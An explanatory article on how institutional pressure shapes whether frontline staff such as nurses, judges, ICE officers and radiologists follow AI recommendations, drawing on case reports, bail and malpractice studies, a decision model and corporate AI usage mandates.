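# Institutional pressure to use AI tools and its effect on frontline decisions

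## What does it mean for an institution to press staff to follow an AI system?

Hospitals, police forces, insurers, courts, child welfare agencies and software companies now buy AI systems that advise their staff on individual cases. Frontline staff, the people who make or carry out decisions in these cases, usually keep the final say. A nurse, a detective or a bail judge can look at the output and do something else. Institutional pressure is anything the organisation does, on purpose or not, that makes it harder or riskier for staff to depart from the output.

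Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She was sure the alert was wrong because the algorithm did not account for the patient's leukemia. As she understood the hospital's rules, she needed a physician's approval to override the alert and could face discipline if she was wrong. So she drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs. The test came back negative. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* retells the episode from a June 2023 report in The Wall Street Journal.

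The hospital described its rules differently, telling the Journal that it recommends the sepsis protocol but does not require it, and that nurses face no discipline for an override unless it is "blatantly against standards of care". Both accounts may be sincere. Beebe acted on what she believed the rule to be, and a policy that permits disagreement does little to help a nurse who believes disagreement is forbidden. The negative test does not settle who was right, because a test for a dangerous condition can be worth doing even if it usually finds nothing.

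### Using a tool and following it

Discussions of "AI adoption" tend to conflate the decision to use a tool with the decision to follow its output. Beebe received the alert without asking for it, so she only had to decide whether to act on it. An engineer whose employer requires an AI coding assistant may have to open it but be free to discard everything it writes.

*Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between an organisation buying a tool, a worker choosing to consult it, and the worker letting its output replace her own first judgement. The study, based on interviews with 16 people in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector, treats consulting the tool as a voluntary choice. A usage mandate, meaning an order or target from leadership that staff use an AI tool, makes consulting it compulsory but leaves open what staff do with the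 output. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) observe in *Computer Says No* that people who decide with algorithmic support often keep responsibility for the decision but mostly have no say in whether or how their employer introduces the system.

Pennsylvania shows that a mandate to use a tool can have little effect. From July 2020, the state's criminal courts were instructed to consult a points-based formula that estimates how likely a defendant is to be convicted again. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 23 judges and other court officials and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool, which some called "worthless". Only 17% of the judges she approached agreed to talk, so the interviews alone are thin evidence, but the state sentencing commission's own first analysis also found no effect on sentencing. Pruss blames county habits about background reports, poor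 communication with judges, and years of compromise that had reduced the tool's display to a small box reading either "Additional Information" or "NA". She does not attribute the judges' behavior to a general distrust of algorithms.

The score behind that box, which runs from 0 to 18, is a prediction, meaning an estimate of how likely something is. "Additional Information" is a recommendation, meaning an output that specifies an action to take. Here the action is to seek more information, typically a background report on the defendant. An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation. A judge can disbelieve a prediction but has nothing to override until someone attaches an action to it.

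Often the institution does the attaching. In a Nevada emergency department, software flagged an elderly woman for sepsis, and the hospital's protocol turned the flag into an instruction to start intravenous fluids. The nurse, Adam Hart, saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and refused, because her failing kidneys might not clear the fluid and it could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to do it anyway. A physician who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, which told the story in February 2026, does not establish whether the woman had sepsis, and for Hart's purposes it hardly mattered. He was rejecting the treatment that the protocol had tied to the prediction, and the prediction could have been perfectly accurate. (The hospital would not discuss the case, but it described AI as a tool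 that supports its staff's judgement and does not replace it.)

### Where the pressure comes from

Pressure reaches frontline staff by four main routes, and one workplace can have all of them.

- Orders and usage targets: managers tell staff to use the tool, or count how often they do, so that anyone who leaves it alone looks uncooperative.
- Money already spent: leaders who have paid for a system want to see it used, and they pass that wish down to the people who work with it.
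- Targets or procedures that penalise overrides: following the system takes a click, while departing from it takes a form, a supervisor's approval or a mark against the worker's figures.
- Fear of blame: a worker who errs along with the system can point to it, while a worker who errs against it stands alone.

The money in the second item is a sunk cost. It cannot be recovered, so it should not affect the next decision. Usage targets also encourage staff to raise the measured number, such as queries sent to an AI tool, without doing the work that the number was meant to track. Staff who override the tool can face extra work, scrutiny, blame or career risk, and these consequences are heaviest when the override turns out badly.

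The evidence that these routes exist is uneven. The evidence on procedures includes a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by National Nurses United, a union, in which 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in their patients' interest. Of those nurses, 31% said they were not allowed to override the algorithm, 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor, and 17% said they could override it, according to Becker's Hospital Review. These are nurses' own accounts, and Beebe's case shows how far such accounts can differ from management's. The evidence on money already spent is even weaker. Scientific American describes hospitals that rushed to buy AI note-taking tools and saved only modest amounts of time, but this doesn't show that anyone trusted the output more because of what the tools cost.

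Fear of blame can also make staff reluctant to use a tool. A legal expert told Yu and colleagues that judges may hesitate to rely on AI because a wrong decision could become a "political liability" when they next run for office. Whether fear of blame pushes workers toward a tool or away from it depends on which mistake they expect others to punish.

### Adherence and error

Adherence is the share of cases in which staff do what the system recommends. Organisations can calculate it from their logs, which makes it a tempting measure of success. The error rate is the share of final decisions that are wrong, whether or not staff followed the system. It is harder to measure because someone has to find out what the right decision was.

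Adherence, or how often staff follow an AI system's recommendations, is a poor measure of how accurate their decisions are. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) asked people to accept or reject 12 loan applications, with AI recommendations that were right on eight and wrong on four. Someone who followed the AI on eight of the 12 would have an adherence rate of 66.7%, but her error rate could be anywhere from zero to 66.7%. She would get every case right if her four overrides fell on the AI's four mistakes, and only four right if they all fell on cases where the AI was correct.

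That range narrows as adherence increases. A person who always follows the AI gets exactly eight decisions right, because she makes the same errors it does. That is two fewer than she would have gotten right alone if her own score would have been ten, and two more if it would have been six.

A high adherence rate may also reflect no influence at all, because someone who would have made the same decision without the system still counts as adhering to it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines reliance only over cases where the person's own recommendation and the AI's differ. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) further sorts these disagreements by who was initially right and whether the person changed her mind. It defines over-reliance as giving up a correct initial answer for the AI's wrong one. An employer that records only the system's output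 and the final decision cannot calculate these measures, because it does not know the worker's initial judgment.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

People also defer to machines without being pressed to. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran one of the original experiments on it, using simulated airline-style flights. Pilots could miss a problem because the automation had not flagged it (an omission error) or act on a false prompt (a commission error). Making some pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who reported feeling accountable checked more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* describes the same association among students. Feeling accountable may not cause the extra care, since careful people may be more likely to feel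 accountable. Still, the pilot results suggest that telling staff they will answer for mistakes may not make them more careful.

In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 more recent studies with a total of 19,774 participants. They emphasize trust in the system, mental overload and the difficulty of verifying an output as factors in automation bias. An institution can make some of these worse without telling anyone to obey the system, for instance by raising caseloads until staff have no time to check its outputs. Incentives may also have affected the laboratory findings. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and reports that many of the nine used online participants who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry.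 Studies of real experts on realistic tasks found weaker effects or none.

Beebe examined the output, judged it wrong and complied anyway, so her case was not automation bias. Jeff Breslin, a Michigan nurse who trains others, gives a closer example in the same Becker's article, where he observes that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over what they see for themselves. Automation bias and compliance under pressure can look identical in research data. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a standard measure of automation bias, the rate at which a wrong output overturns an initially correct judgement. That measure would count both a worker who came to believe the output and one who gave in to her supervisor.

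Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice even where it is more accurate than one's own judgement. The term goes back to a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. *Human aversion?* (2025) summarises that study as finding that people punish algorithms for errors they would forgive in a human. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in Psychological Bulletin of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, tries to explain why some experiments find aversion and others the reverse. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people preferred AI when they thought both that it was more capable than humans and that the task needed no personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred a human. Much frontline work fails the second condition almost by definition, since a bail hearing or a child welfare referral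 is about one particular person.

Pressure to follow a system could therefore improve decisions where staff would otherwise ignore a tool that outperforms them. A worker who ignores a bad tool is not showing algorithm aversion in this sense, even if her managers say she is.

### Same tool, same cases, different incentives

To show that pressure itself changed a decision, a researcher has to hold the tool and the cases fixed and vary only what the worker stands to gain or lose. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) came close to this by varying only the pay of 180 online participants. Everyone saw images from the same set of 30 blurry pictures, with the same AI suggestions and a five-minute limit, and could either accept the AI's label or work out their own.

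| Pay for a correct answer | Share of AI suggestions accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6p, however reached | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| 3p, plus 3p for solving it oneself | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| 3p, plus 6p for solving it oneself where the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

Bonuses of a few pence changed how often participants accepted the AI's labels by as much as 37 percentage points, but changed accuracy by only about one point. The 37-point figure probably overstates the change in acceptance. Under the flat 3p bonus, participants often chose to "solve" a picture and then entered the same label as the AI, at a rate of 45.4% compared with 17.3% with no bonus. Some must have reached that label on their own, but participants also admitted copying the AI's label for the money.

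Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, used a setting closer to a real job. He hired 450 freelancers to categorise images with AI help and told them that an evaluator's feedback would decide who got more work at double the pay. For some workers, the evaluator saw only their accuracy. For others, the evaluator also saw how often they had switched their answer to the AI's. The second group switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the first, and their accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 79.1%. They switched less often although they knew the evaluator had been told to judge only expected accuracy. In this case, fear of looking bad raised the error rate by making workers less willing to take AI advice they should have followed.

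Beebe described pressure from penalties for overrides, but neither experiment penalised anyone for overriding the AI. The effect of such penalties is hard to isolate outside the laboratory because incentives seldom change alone. Almog points to earlier research in which judges changed how they used algorithmic recommendations under greater public scrutiny, but the scrutiny rose as re-election approached, so their career incentives also shifted. On a ward like Beebe's, a clean comparison would give nurses the same alerts for similar patients and require a physician's approval for an override in only half the cases, chosen at random. Each nurse would also have to write down whether she believed the alert before acting.

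## Why would someone follow advice they think is wrong?

Melissa Beebe, the Sacramento nurse, drew blood from a patient she was sure did not have sepsis. This may have been the sensible choice for someone in her position. If she had ignored the alert and been right, she would have spared the patient a needle but gained nothing herself. If she had been wrong, she believed she could have faced discipline. A nurse can therefore be fairly confident that an alert is false and still be better off following it.

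*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this kind of reasoning mathematically. It assumes that a recommendation can change both what a person believes about the case and how bad a mistake will be for her.

### A penalty for being wrong against the tool

In the model, a person chooses between a safe action and a risky one without knowing whether the case will turn out good or bad. The running example is a judge setting bail, where jailing the defendant is the safe action and releasing him is the risky one. The outcome is bad if he commits a crime or fails to return to court after being released.

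The judge and the algorithm each use information the other lacks. The judge hears the defendant answer questions, while the algorithm draws on the records of many earlier defendants. The algorithm's designer decides in advance which predictions will produce a recommendation to jail. The judge then combines the recommendation with what she knows and decides.

She can make two mistakes. Jailing someone who would have behaved costs society c_I, and releasing someone who then offends or disappears costs society c_II. Correct decisions cost nothing. If p is the chance of the bad outcome, releasing the defendant costs p × c_II on average, and jailing him costs (1 − p) × c_I. Release is the better choice as long as it costs no more than jail, which works out to:

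p ≤ c_I / (c_I + c_II)

Now suppose the judge suffers a personal penalty, D, if she releases someone against a recommendation to jail and the bad outcome follows. The cost to society of that mistake is still c_II, but the cost to her is c_II + D. Whenever the tool recommends jail, she will therefore release the defendant only if:

p ≤ c_I / (c_I + c_II + D)

The cost of deviating includes every way an override can hurt or burden the person who makes it. D is only the part that applies when the override turns out badly. The model leaves out burdens that apply even when the override is right, such as a form that staff must fill in every time.

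Suppose a judge gives a needless jailing a weight of 1 and a bad release a weight of 4, and the penalty for a bad release against a recommendation to jail adds 5. Without the penalty, she releases anyone whose risk is at most 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. With it, her limit when the tool recommends jail falls to 1/(1 + 4 + 5), or 10%. If she puts a defendant's risk at 15%, she would follow a recommendation to jail him, even though she would release him if there were no penalty.

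| Decision | Expected cost to society | Expected cost to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.15 × 4 = 0.60 | 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 |
| Jail | 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 | 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 |

She jails him, which raises society's expected loss from 0.60 to 0.85. She made her 15% estimate after weighing the recommendation, so it already reflects everything she could learn about him from the tool. She still thinks releasing him would be better for society, so, like Beebe, she is not showing automation bias.

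The penalty changes her decisions only in the close cases, between 10% and 20%, because she already releases defendants below that range and jails those above it. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a person who is certain of the outcome has no reason to fear a penalty for being wrong, but someone facing a very uncertain case may base the whole decision on agreeing with the algorithm.

They also prove that, in general, adherence to the recommendation never falls as the penalty grows, and neither does the expected loss to society. With a large enough penalty, the judge overrides the tool only when she is practically sure. An organisation in this position could see its adherence figures improve while its decisions got worse.

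Advice can do more harm than no advice. Without a penalty, a judge who interprets a recommendation correctly cannot do worse on average by seeing it, because she can disregard it. But suppose there is a penalty and the tool recommends jail for every defendant. Its recommendations contain no information about any of them, yet her limit drops to 10%, so she jails everyone whose risk is between 10% and 20%, all of whom she would have released without the tool.

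These results assume that the judge otherwise weighs the two mistakes as society does and that she interprets the recommendation correctly. If a judge gives a bad release a weight of only 1.5 instead of 4, her limit without any penalty is 40%, which is far too lenient by society's standard. A penalty of 2.5 for overriding a recommendation to jail would lower it to society's limit of 20%. A penalty might also offset algorithm aversion. The model therefore explains how pressure can make decisions worse, but not how often it does.

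### Where the penalty comes from

McLaughlin and Spiess give institutional reasons for the penalty. Bad outcomes lead to audits and lawsuits, and a mistaken override looks worse in hindsight than a mistake made by following the recommendation. A doctor defending a malpractice case has to show that she followed accepted practice. A manager can more easily explain a bad hire if the candidate did well on the pre-employment test.

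Someone may follow advice they think is wrong because they expect a harsher penalty for being too lenient than for being too cautious. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test against the algorithm's advice may annoy an insurer, but she is unlikely to be sued. A judge who jails a harmless defendant will probably never find out, because nobody sees how the defendant would have behaved if released. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes Keith White, who spent 83 days in a Kentucky jail before his trial in a drug and gun case because he could not pay $7,500 in bail. Nobody can know whether he would have returned to court if he had been released without bail. If only lenient mistakes are visible, overriding a recommendation to be cautious is much riskier than overriding a recommendation to be lenient.

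McLaughlin and Spiess also derive the same behavior from psychology, with no institution involved. Prospect theory, a standard account of how people choose under risk, holds that people measure gains and losses from a reference point and feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. If the recommended action is the reference point, a judge who feels losses 2.25 times as strongly as gains will behave exactly as if D were 5 in the bail example, since 4 × 2.25 is 9. Researchers therefore cannot identify institutional pressure from excess adherence alone, because it could come from a punitive employer or from a worker's own dread of having gone against the advice.

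### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Testing the idea requires a case where an organisation introduces a recommendation without changing the information behind it. Organisations usually introduce predictions and recommendations together, but Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found an exception in Kentucky.

Court employees there were already scoring defendants from 0 to 24 with a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal history. An officer then phoned a judge to describe the case and could mention whether the defendant's risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 and above). The judge did not hear the exact score and usually decided within minutes.

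In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright calls this "lenient bail". The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the scoring formula did not change. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk". Still, following the recommendation would have meant a large change in practice, since about 90% of defendants scored low or moderate but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32% of cases.

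Here the recommendation favored the risky action, so the incentive was the opposite of the one in the worked example. Albright theorizes that a recommendation to be lenient makes a bad release less damaging for the judge, who can blame the legislature. With the numbers used above, if a judge's penalty for a bad release is normally 9, her limit is 10%. If the recommendation reduces that penalty to 4, her limit rises to 20%, and she releases the defendant at 15%.

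The rival theory is that recommendations matter only for the information they convey. Kentucky judges already had access to the risk levels, so if that theory were right, the new law should have changed nothing.

Albright analyzed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013 in two ways. One was a difference-in-differences design, which measures how much decisions changed for low- and moderate-risk defendants and subtracts any change for high-risk defendants over the same period, to account for judges becoming more lenient in general. Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, an increase of roughly 50%. The two groups had been moving in parallel before the law, but there were less than three months of earlier data to check this because Kentucky had revised the formula in March 2011.

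The other design, called differences-in-discontinuities, compared defendants on either side of the border between moderate and high risk. Defendants who score 13 and 14 are nearly identical in risk, but the recommendation covered only those at 13 or below. After the law, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the border than just above it. Some of that gap had other causes, since judges heard one group described as "moderate" risk and the other as "high", and the high-risk group had more felony convictions. Those differences also existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 points, or about 40% of the 16% lenient-bail rate among defendants who scored 14.

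One serious complication is that the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional, so some may have been hearing it for the first time. Albright estimated how many by looking at the border between low and moderate risk. Defendants on both sides of that border got the same recommendation, so a change in the gap between the two sides should reflect greater use of the risk levels. The gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which implies that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. Correcting for the other 20% puts the effect of the recommendation itself at 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40% for defendants near the moderate-high border. The correction assumes that judges had consulted the levels equally often at both borders.

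Albright then ran a simpler check on defendants who faced only misdemeanor charges and had a score of zero, meaning no convictions, missed court dates or pending cases. Any judge could tell from the phone call that they were low-risk, so hearing the label would have added almost nothing. Lenient bail for this group still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%. This is probably the study's most persuasive result, because the increase is hard to explain by new information.

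### Was it fear of blame?

Albright's data show what judges decided, but not why. She describes the results as "consistent with" recommendations reducing judges' liability, and told McKay that some of the blame for a lenient choice may pass to the legislature. Her direct evidence for that motive comes from elsewhere. Judges in New York City reportedly said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A school therapist, asked about overriding a tool that had flagged someone as high-risk, found it hard to imagine how "you're just going to let them go".

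Other motives would produce the same numbers. Judges may have felt obliged to respect a statute, regardless of their reputations. They may have taken the recommendation as guidance about how much risk the public would accept, or followed a default to avoid having to give a reason. The recommendation may also have conveyed some information. "Moderate" only ranks a defendant against other defendants, so a judge could have inferred from the law that moderate-risk people offend less often than she had supposed. This last explanation does not fit first-time misdemeanor defendants well, but the others do. Reduced liability is a reasonable inference from the Kentucky data, and Albright has good evidence that judges were not responding only to information, but the study does not separate fear of blame from obedience or habit.

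Albright measures whether the judge set lenient bail. The study does not report whether the additional defendants who got it came back to court or committed new crimes, so it does not measure errors. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, examined those outcomes for the same law, using more than one million criminal cases. She found that the law significantly changed how judges set bail but led to only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. Failures to appear and pretrial crime both went up.

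The increase in pretrial crime is still not an error rate, because it covers only one side of the trade. When judges release more people, some will miss court or commit crimes, while others will avoid a needless stay in jail. Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on the size of c_I and c_II. Stevenson measured the effect of the whole policy, including the requirement to consult the risk levels.

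Kentucky's judges also often overrode the recommendation. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67% after the law, when full adherence would have raised it by 37 points. The median judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of these defendants. Many defendants who are given money bail pay it and go home, which helps explain how lenient bail could rise so much more than releases did. A recommendation can have a large effect on cases near a judge's limit even if judges reject it most of the time.

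### When the tool stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers use software that assesses flight risk and danger when they decide whether to detain or release people facing deportation. Until June 5, 2017, the software could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. After that date, it never recommended release. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions just before and just after the change, reasoning that gradual trends could not explain a sudden shift. Releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

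The software was now recommending detention in more than nine out of ten cases. A recommendation that almost everybody gets carries very little information about any one person, so an officer who used it only as information should have started to discount it. But Hausman found that officers became only slightly more likely to override it. When they did order a release, supervisors became more likely to overrule them.

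Even before the change, officers overrode recommendations to release well over half the time and virtually never overrode recommendations to detain. One would expect this pattern if officers faced the lopsided penalty McLaughlin and Spiess describe, but also if they simply preferred detention, whatever the software recommended. Hausman contrasts them with criminal court judges, who in one study overrode more than half of detention recommendations, and suggests that the officers' lack of independence may explain the difference. If a supervisor can reverse a release on the spot, an officer has a reason to avoid ordering one even without fear of being blamed for a crime months later, and even if the release would have turned out well.

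ICE changed how its software scored flight risk at the same time as it removed the release option, and Hausman could not separate the two effects. Kentucky is therefore the cleaner test of what a recommendation does by itself. The ICE case is better evidence of how much an agency can change by editing its software without changing its officers' formal powers. Vice's *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention* quotes an ICE spokesman as saying that "final custody decisions are always made by ICE deportation officers". Officers formally had that authority both before and after releases fell by half.

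### Do jurors blame doctors for rejecting AI advice?

Neither study of detention observed the penalty. Researchers studying medical malpractice have instead asked the people who might impose such a penalty.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented more than 1,300 members of the public with lawsuits against a fictional radiologist, in an experiment published in NEJM AI in June 2025. In one case, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The researchers randomly varied whether AI had also examined the scan, what it had found, and whether participants learned how often it made mistakes. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

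| What participants read about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI involved | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time, with the same harm to the patient. His chance of losing the case was nearly 20 percentage points higher when he had overruled a correct AI than when he had no AI. This is about as close as anyone has come to observing D, though the study measured only the chance of losing a case, and a doctor's personal loss would also include money, time and reputation.

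Some of this extra blame may be fair. If software detected the bleed, a juror might reasonably conclude that a careful radiologist should have seen it too, or at least looked again after the warning. Bernstein suspects a less reasonable cause, that people tend to think of AI as magic and assume it is always right. The drop from 50% to about a third when participants learned the AI's error rate partly supports him, since a miss looks more forgivable once people know that the software also misses things.

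A follow-up experiment by much the same team, published in Nature Health in March 2026, tested whether a second look would help. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who found no bleeding on a brain scan that the AI had correctly flagged. In one version, he looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, he interpreted the scan before seeing the AI's result, then looked again after the AI flagged it. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient after a single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after two. Because the radiologist disagreed with the AI in both versions, much of the penalty seems to depend on whether he appeared to have taken enough care before disagreeing.

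Grayson Baird, a co-author, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you". He argues that this gives radiologists an incentive to go along with the AI, and that patients suffer anxiety, discomfort and unnecessary follow-up tests as a result. In the model, c_I represents these harms. But the experiments tested jurors, not radiologists, so the claim that doctors order more tests for this reason is an inference.

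### Unusual advice and ordinary advice

Legal scholars had worried that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following AI advice when it departs from conventional treatment. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested this with a fictional cancer patient who was harmed after chemotherapy. The AI recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the doctor either followed its advice or gave the other dose. Participants imagined being jurors or medical experts in a lawsuit and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. The study included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on appointed medical experts, while American courts use juries.

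| Who rated the decision | Standard advice, accepted | Standard advice, rejected | Nonstandard advice, accepted | Nonstandard advice, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |

All three groups thought worse of a doctor who rejected standard advice than of one who accepted it. When the advice was nonstandard, they judged the doctor about the same whether the doctor accepted or rejected it.

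A doctor who rejects standard advice also gives an unusual dose, so isolating the effect of going against the AI requires comparing doctors who gave the same dose. Among US adults, a doctor who gave the nonstandard dose scored 5.16 if the AI had recommended it and 4.74 if it had not. A doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 with the AI's support and 5.03 without it. The AI's support therefore raised the score by about 0.4 points for either dose. The German results are less consistent. The AI's support clearly helped only for the nonstandard dose among physicians, and only for the standard dose among the general public.

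This suggests that the pressure to follow AI is strongest when it recommends what most doctors would do anyway. A doctor with good reason to treat an unusual patient differently would then be going against both the AI and standard care. When the AI recommends something unusual, she risks roughly as much blame for following it as for rejecting it, so she is free to use her own judgement.

The effects are modest, and even the worst-rated decisions scored above the midpoint of the scale. Participants judged a single invented case in which the patient was always harmed. Real jurors hear from opposing experts and argue with each other. Tacconelli and colleagues note that there are not yet enough real negligence cases involving medical AI to study.

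### When following the AI is punished too

A doctor who agrees with the AI can still be blamed. In the 2025 brain-bleed experiment, half of the participants sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed, only slightly fewer than when there was no AI. Doctors seem to expect this. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one psychiatrist imagined trusting a machine's assessment of a patient who then died by suicide, and concluded, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault". Physicians in the same study also worried about their legal position if they departed from the AI's recommendation. A consultant psychiatrist in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* thought he would "probably" be liable for harm even if he had followed the AI, because he was the clinician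 of record.

Some people are punished mainly for following AI advice. Freelancers in Almog's study took less advice from AI when an evaluator could see them taking it, because they feared being penalized for agreeing with the tool.

People are pushed toward a tool when they would be blamed more for a mistake made against its advice than for one made by following it. If the judge in the bail example suffered the penalty of 5 for every bad release, whatever the tool had recommended, her limit would always be 10%. She would jail more people than she should, but the recommendation would influence her only through the information it contained. The jurors in the brain-bleed experiment were harsh on the radiologist in every version, and harsher when he had overruled a correct AI. A radiologist who expected to face them would have reason to be careful with every scan, and an additional reason to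 order more tests when the AI had flagged one.

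## What do employees do when they are ordered to use an AI tool?

Pennsylvania's judges mostly ignored a sentencing tool they were instructed to consult. A company that logs every use of its AI tools can see which employees ignore them, and since 2025 several large employers have started to use such information in decisions about pay and promotion. Employees could then be penalized for not using a tool, but they can avoid the penalty by using it without believing or acting on its output.

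### How the mandates spread

In April 2025, Luis von Ahn, chief executive of the language-learning company Duolingo, announced that it would be "AI-first" and would assess employees on their use of AI. That November, Meta told staff that their 2026 performance reviews would cover their "AI-driven impact", according to HR Grapevine's *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026* (2025). Google managers told some sales and strategy staff that AI use would count in their reviews, and gave some of them informal weekly quotas. People Matters' *Google increases pressure on employees to adopt AI* relays these accounts from Business Insider and includes Google's reply that managers have discretion over whether to evaluate people this way.

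Accenture, the consulting firm, told senior managers in February 2026 that promotion to leadership would require "regular adoption" of AI, and it began collecting some senior employees' weekly log-ins. Staff in 12 European countries and those working on US federal contracts are exempt. Two people who knew about the policy doubted that the tools were useful and described some as "broken slop generators", according to The Irish Times' *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026). A log-in shows only that somebody opened the tool, so a manager who doubts its usefulness could log in every week without using it for work. KPMG and Ring also tie AI use to employees' pay and prospects, according to Fortune (2026).

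Some of these companies soon changed course. Duolingo's employees had begun to ask whether the company wanted them to use AI for its own sake, and in April 2026 von Ahn said it had stopped assessing them on their AI use. He said AI can often help people do their jobs, "but if it can't, I'm not going to force you to do that" (Munis, *‘I’m not going to force you’*, 2026). *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June, Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' AI use and Amazon had scrapped a usage leaderboard.

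In September, Meta told its engineers that it would not judge their impact by adoption dashboards or by counts of tokens, the units of text usually used to measure AI use. By then, people in the industry used the word "tokenmaxxing" for running up AI use to look good in company statistics. A Meta spokesman described the change as a clarification and said that the company had always evaluated people on their contributions. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* that some employees disagreed.

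ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026) reports that companies were also worried about their bills, which were rising without a similar rise in productivity. These reversals therefore do not prove that the targets failed to change how people work.

These stories also don't show how common mandates are. They concern a few well-known companies and rely heavily on leaked memos and unnamed staff. Surveys by software vendors are a poor substitute. WalkMe, an SAP subsidiary that sells software for getting employees to use digital tools, found that more than a third of employees had skipped AI on some tasks because it would interrupt them or slow them down. CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?* cites a WalkMe survey finding that more than half of white-collar employees abandon their AI tools and go back to working by hand. WalkMe profits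 if employers believe they have this problem, and neither figure measures how common mandates are.

### Why a usage target invites gaming

An employer would like to reward useful work with AI, but it can seldom tell whether a particular query helped anyone, while it can easily count queries. An employee can raise the count by finding another task that the tool is good for, or by typing anything at all and ignoring the answer. She can do the latter in a few seconds, as many times as she likes.

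Suppose a salesperson has 60 good uses for the tool each month and, left alone, sends 60 queries. If her employer demands 200, she has to find 140 more. Some of these may be experiments that teach her a new use for the tool, but the rest will be padding. If the employer then cuts the target to 100, she needs only 40 extra queries. The company's dashboard would show her AI use falling by half, even though she still used it for the same 60 tasks.

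This is gaming, a general problem that management scholars were writing about long before AI. Steven Kerr's 1975 article on it is titled "On the Folly of Rewarding A, while Hoping for B". Goodhart's law is a related rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Employers can try to reward results instead. Omnisend, a marketing software company, offers raises of 2% to 4% to outstanding AI users, whom it judges partly on how much time and money their AI use saves. Employees would not earn this raise by making up queries, but they might by overstating the hours saved. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that employees already exaggerate to their bosses how much AI has helped them. They may also want credit for using AI without seeming to depend on it, since supervisors in one set of experiments were far less willing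 to trust a report if its author had used AI (24% against 68%) (Tangermann, 2026, *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*).

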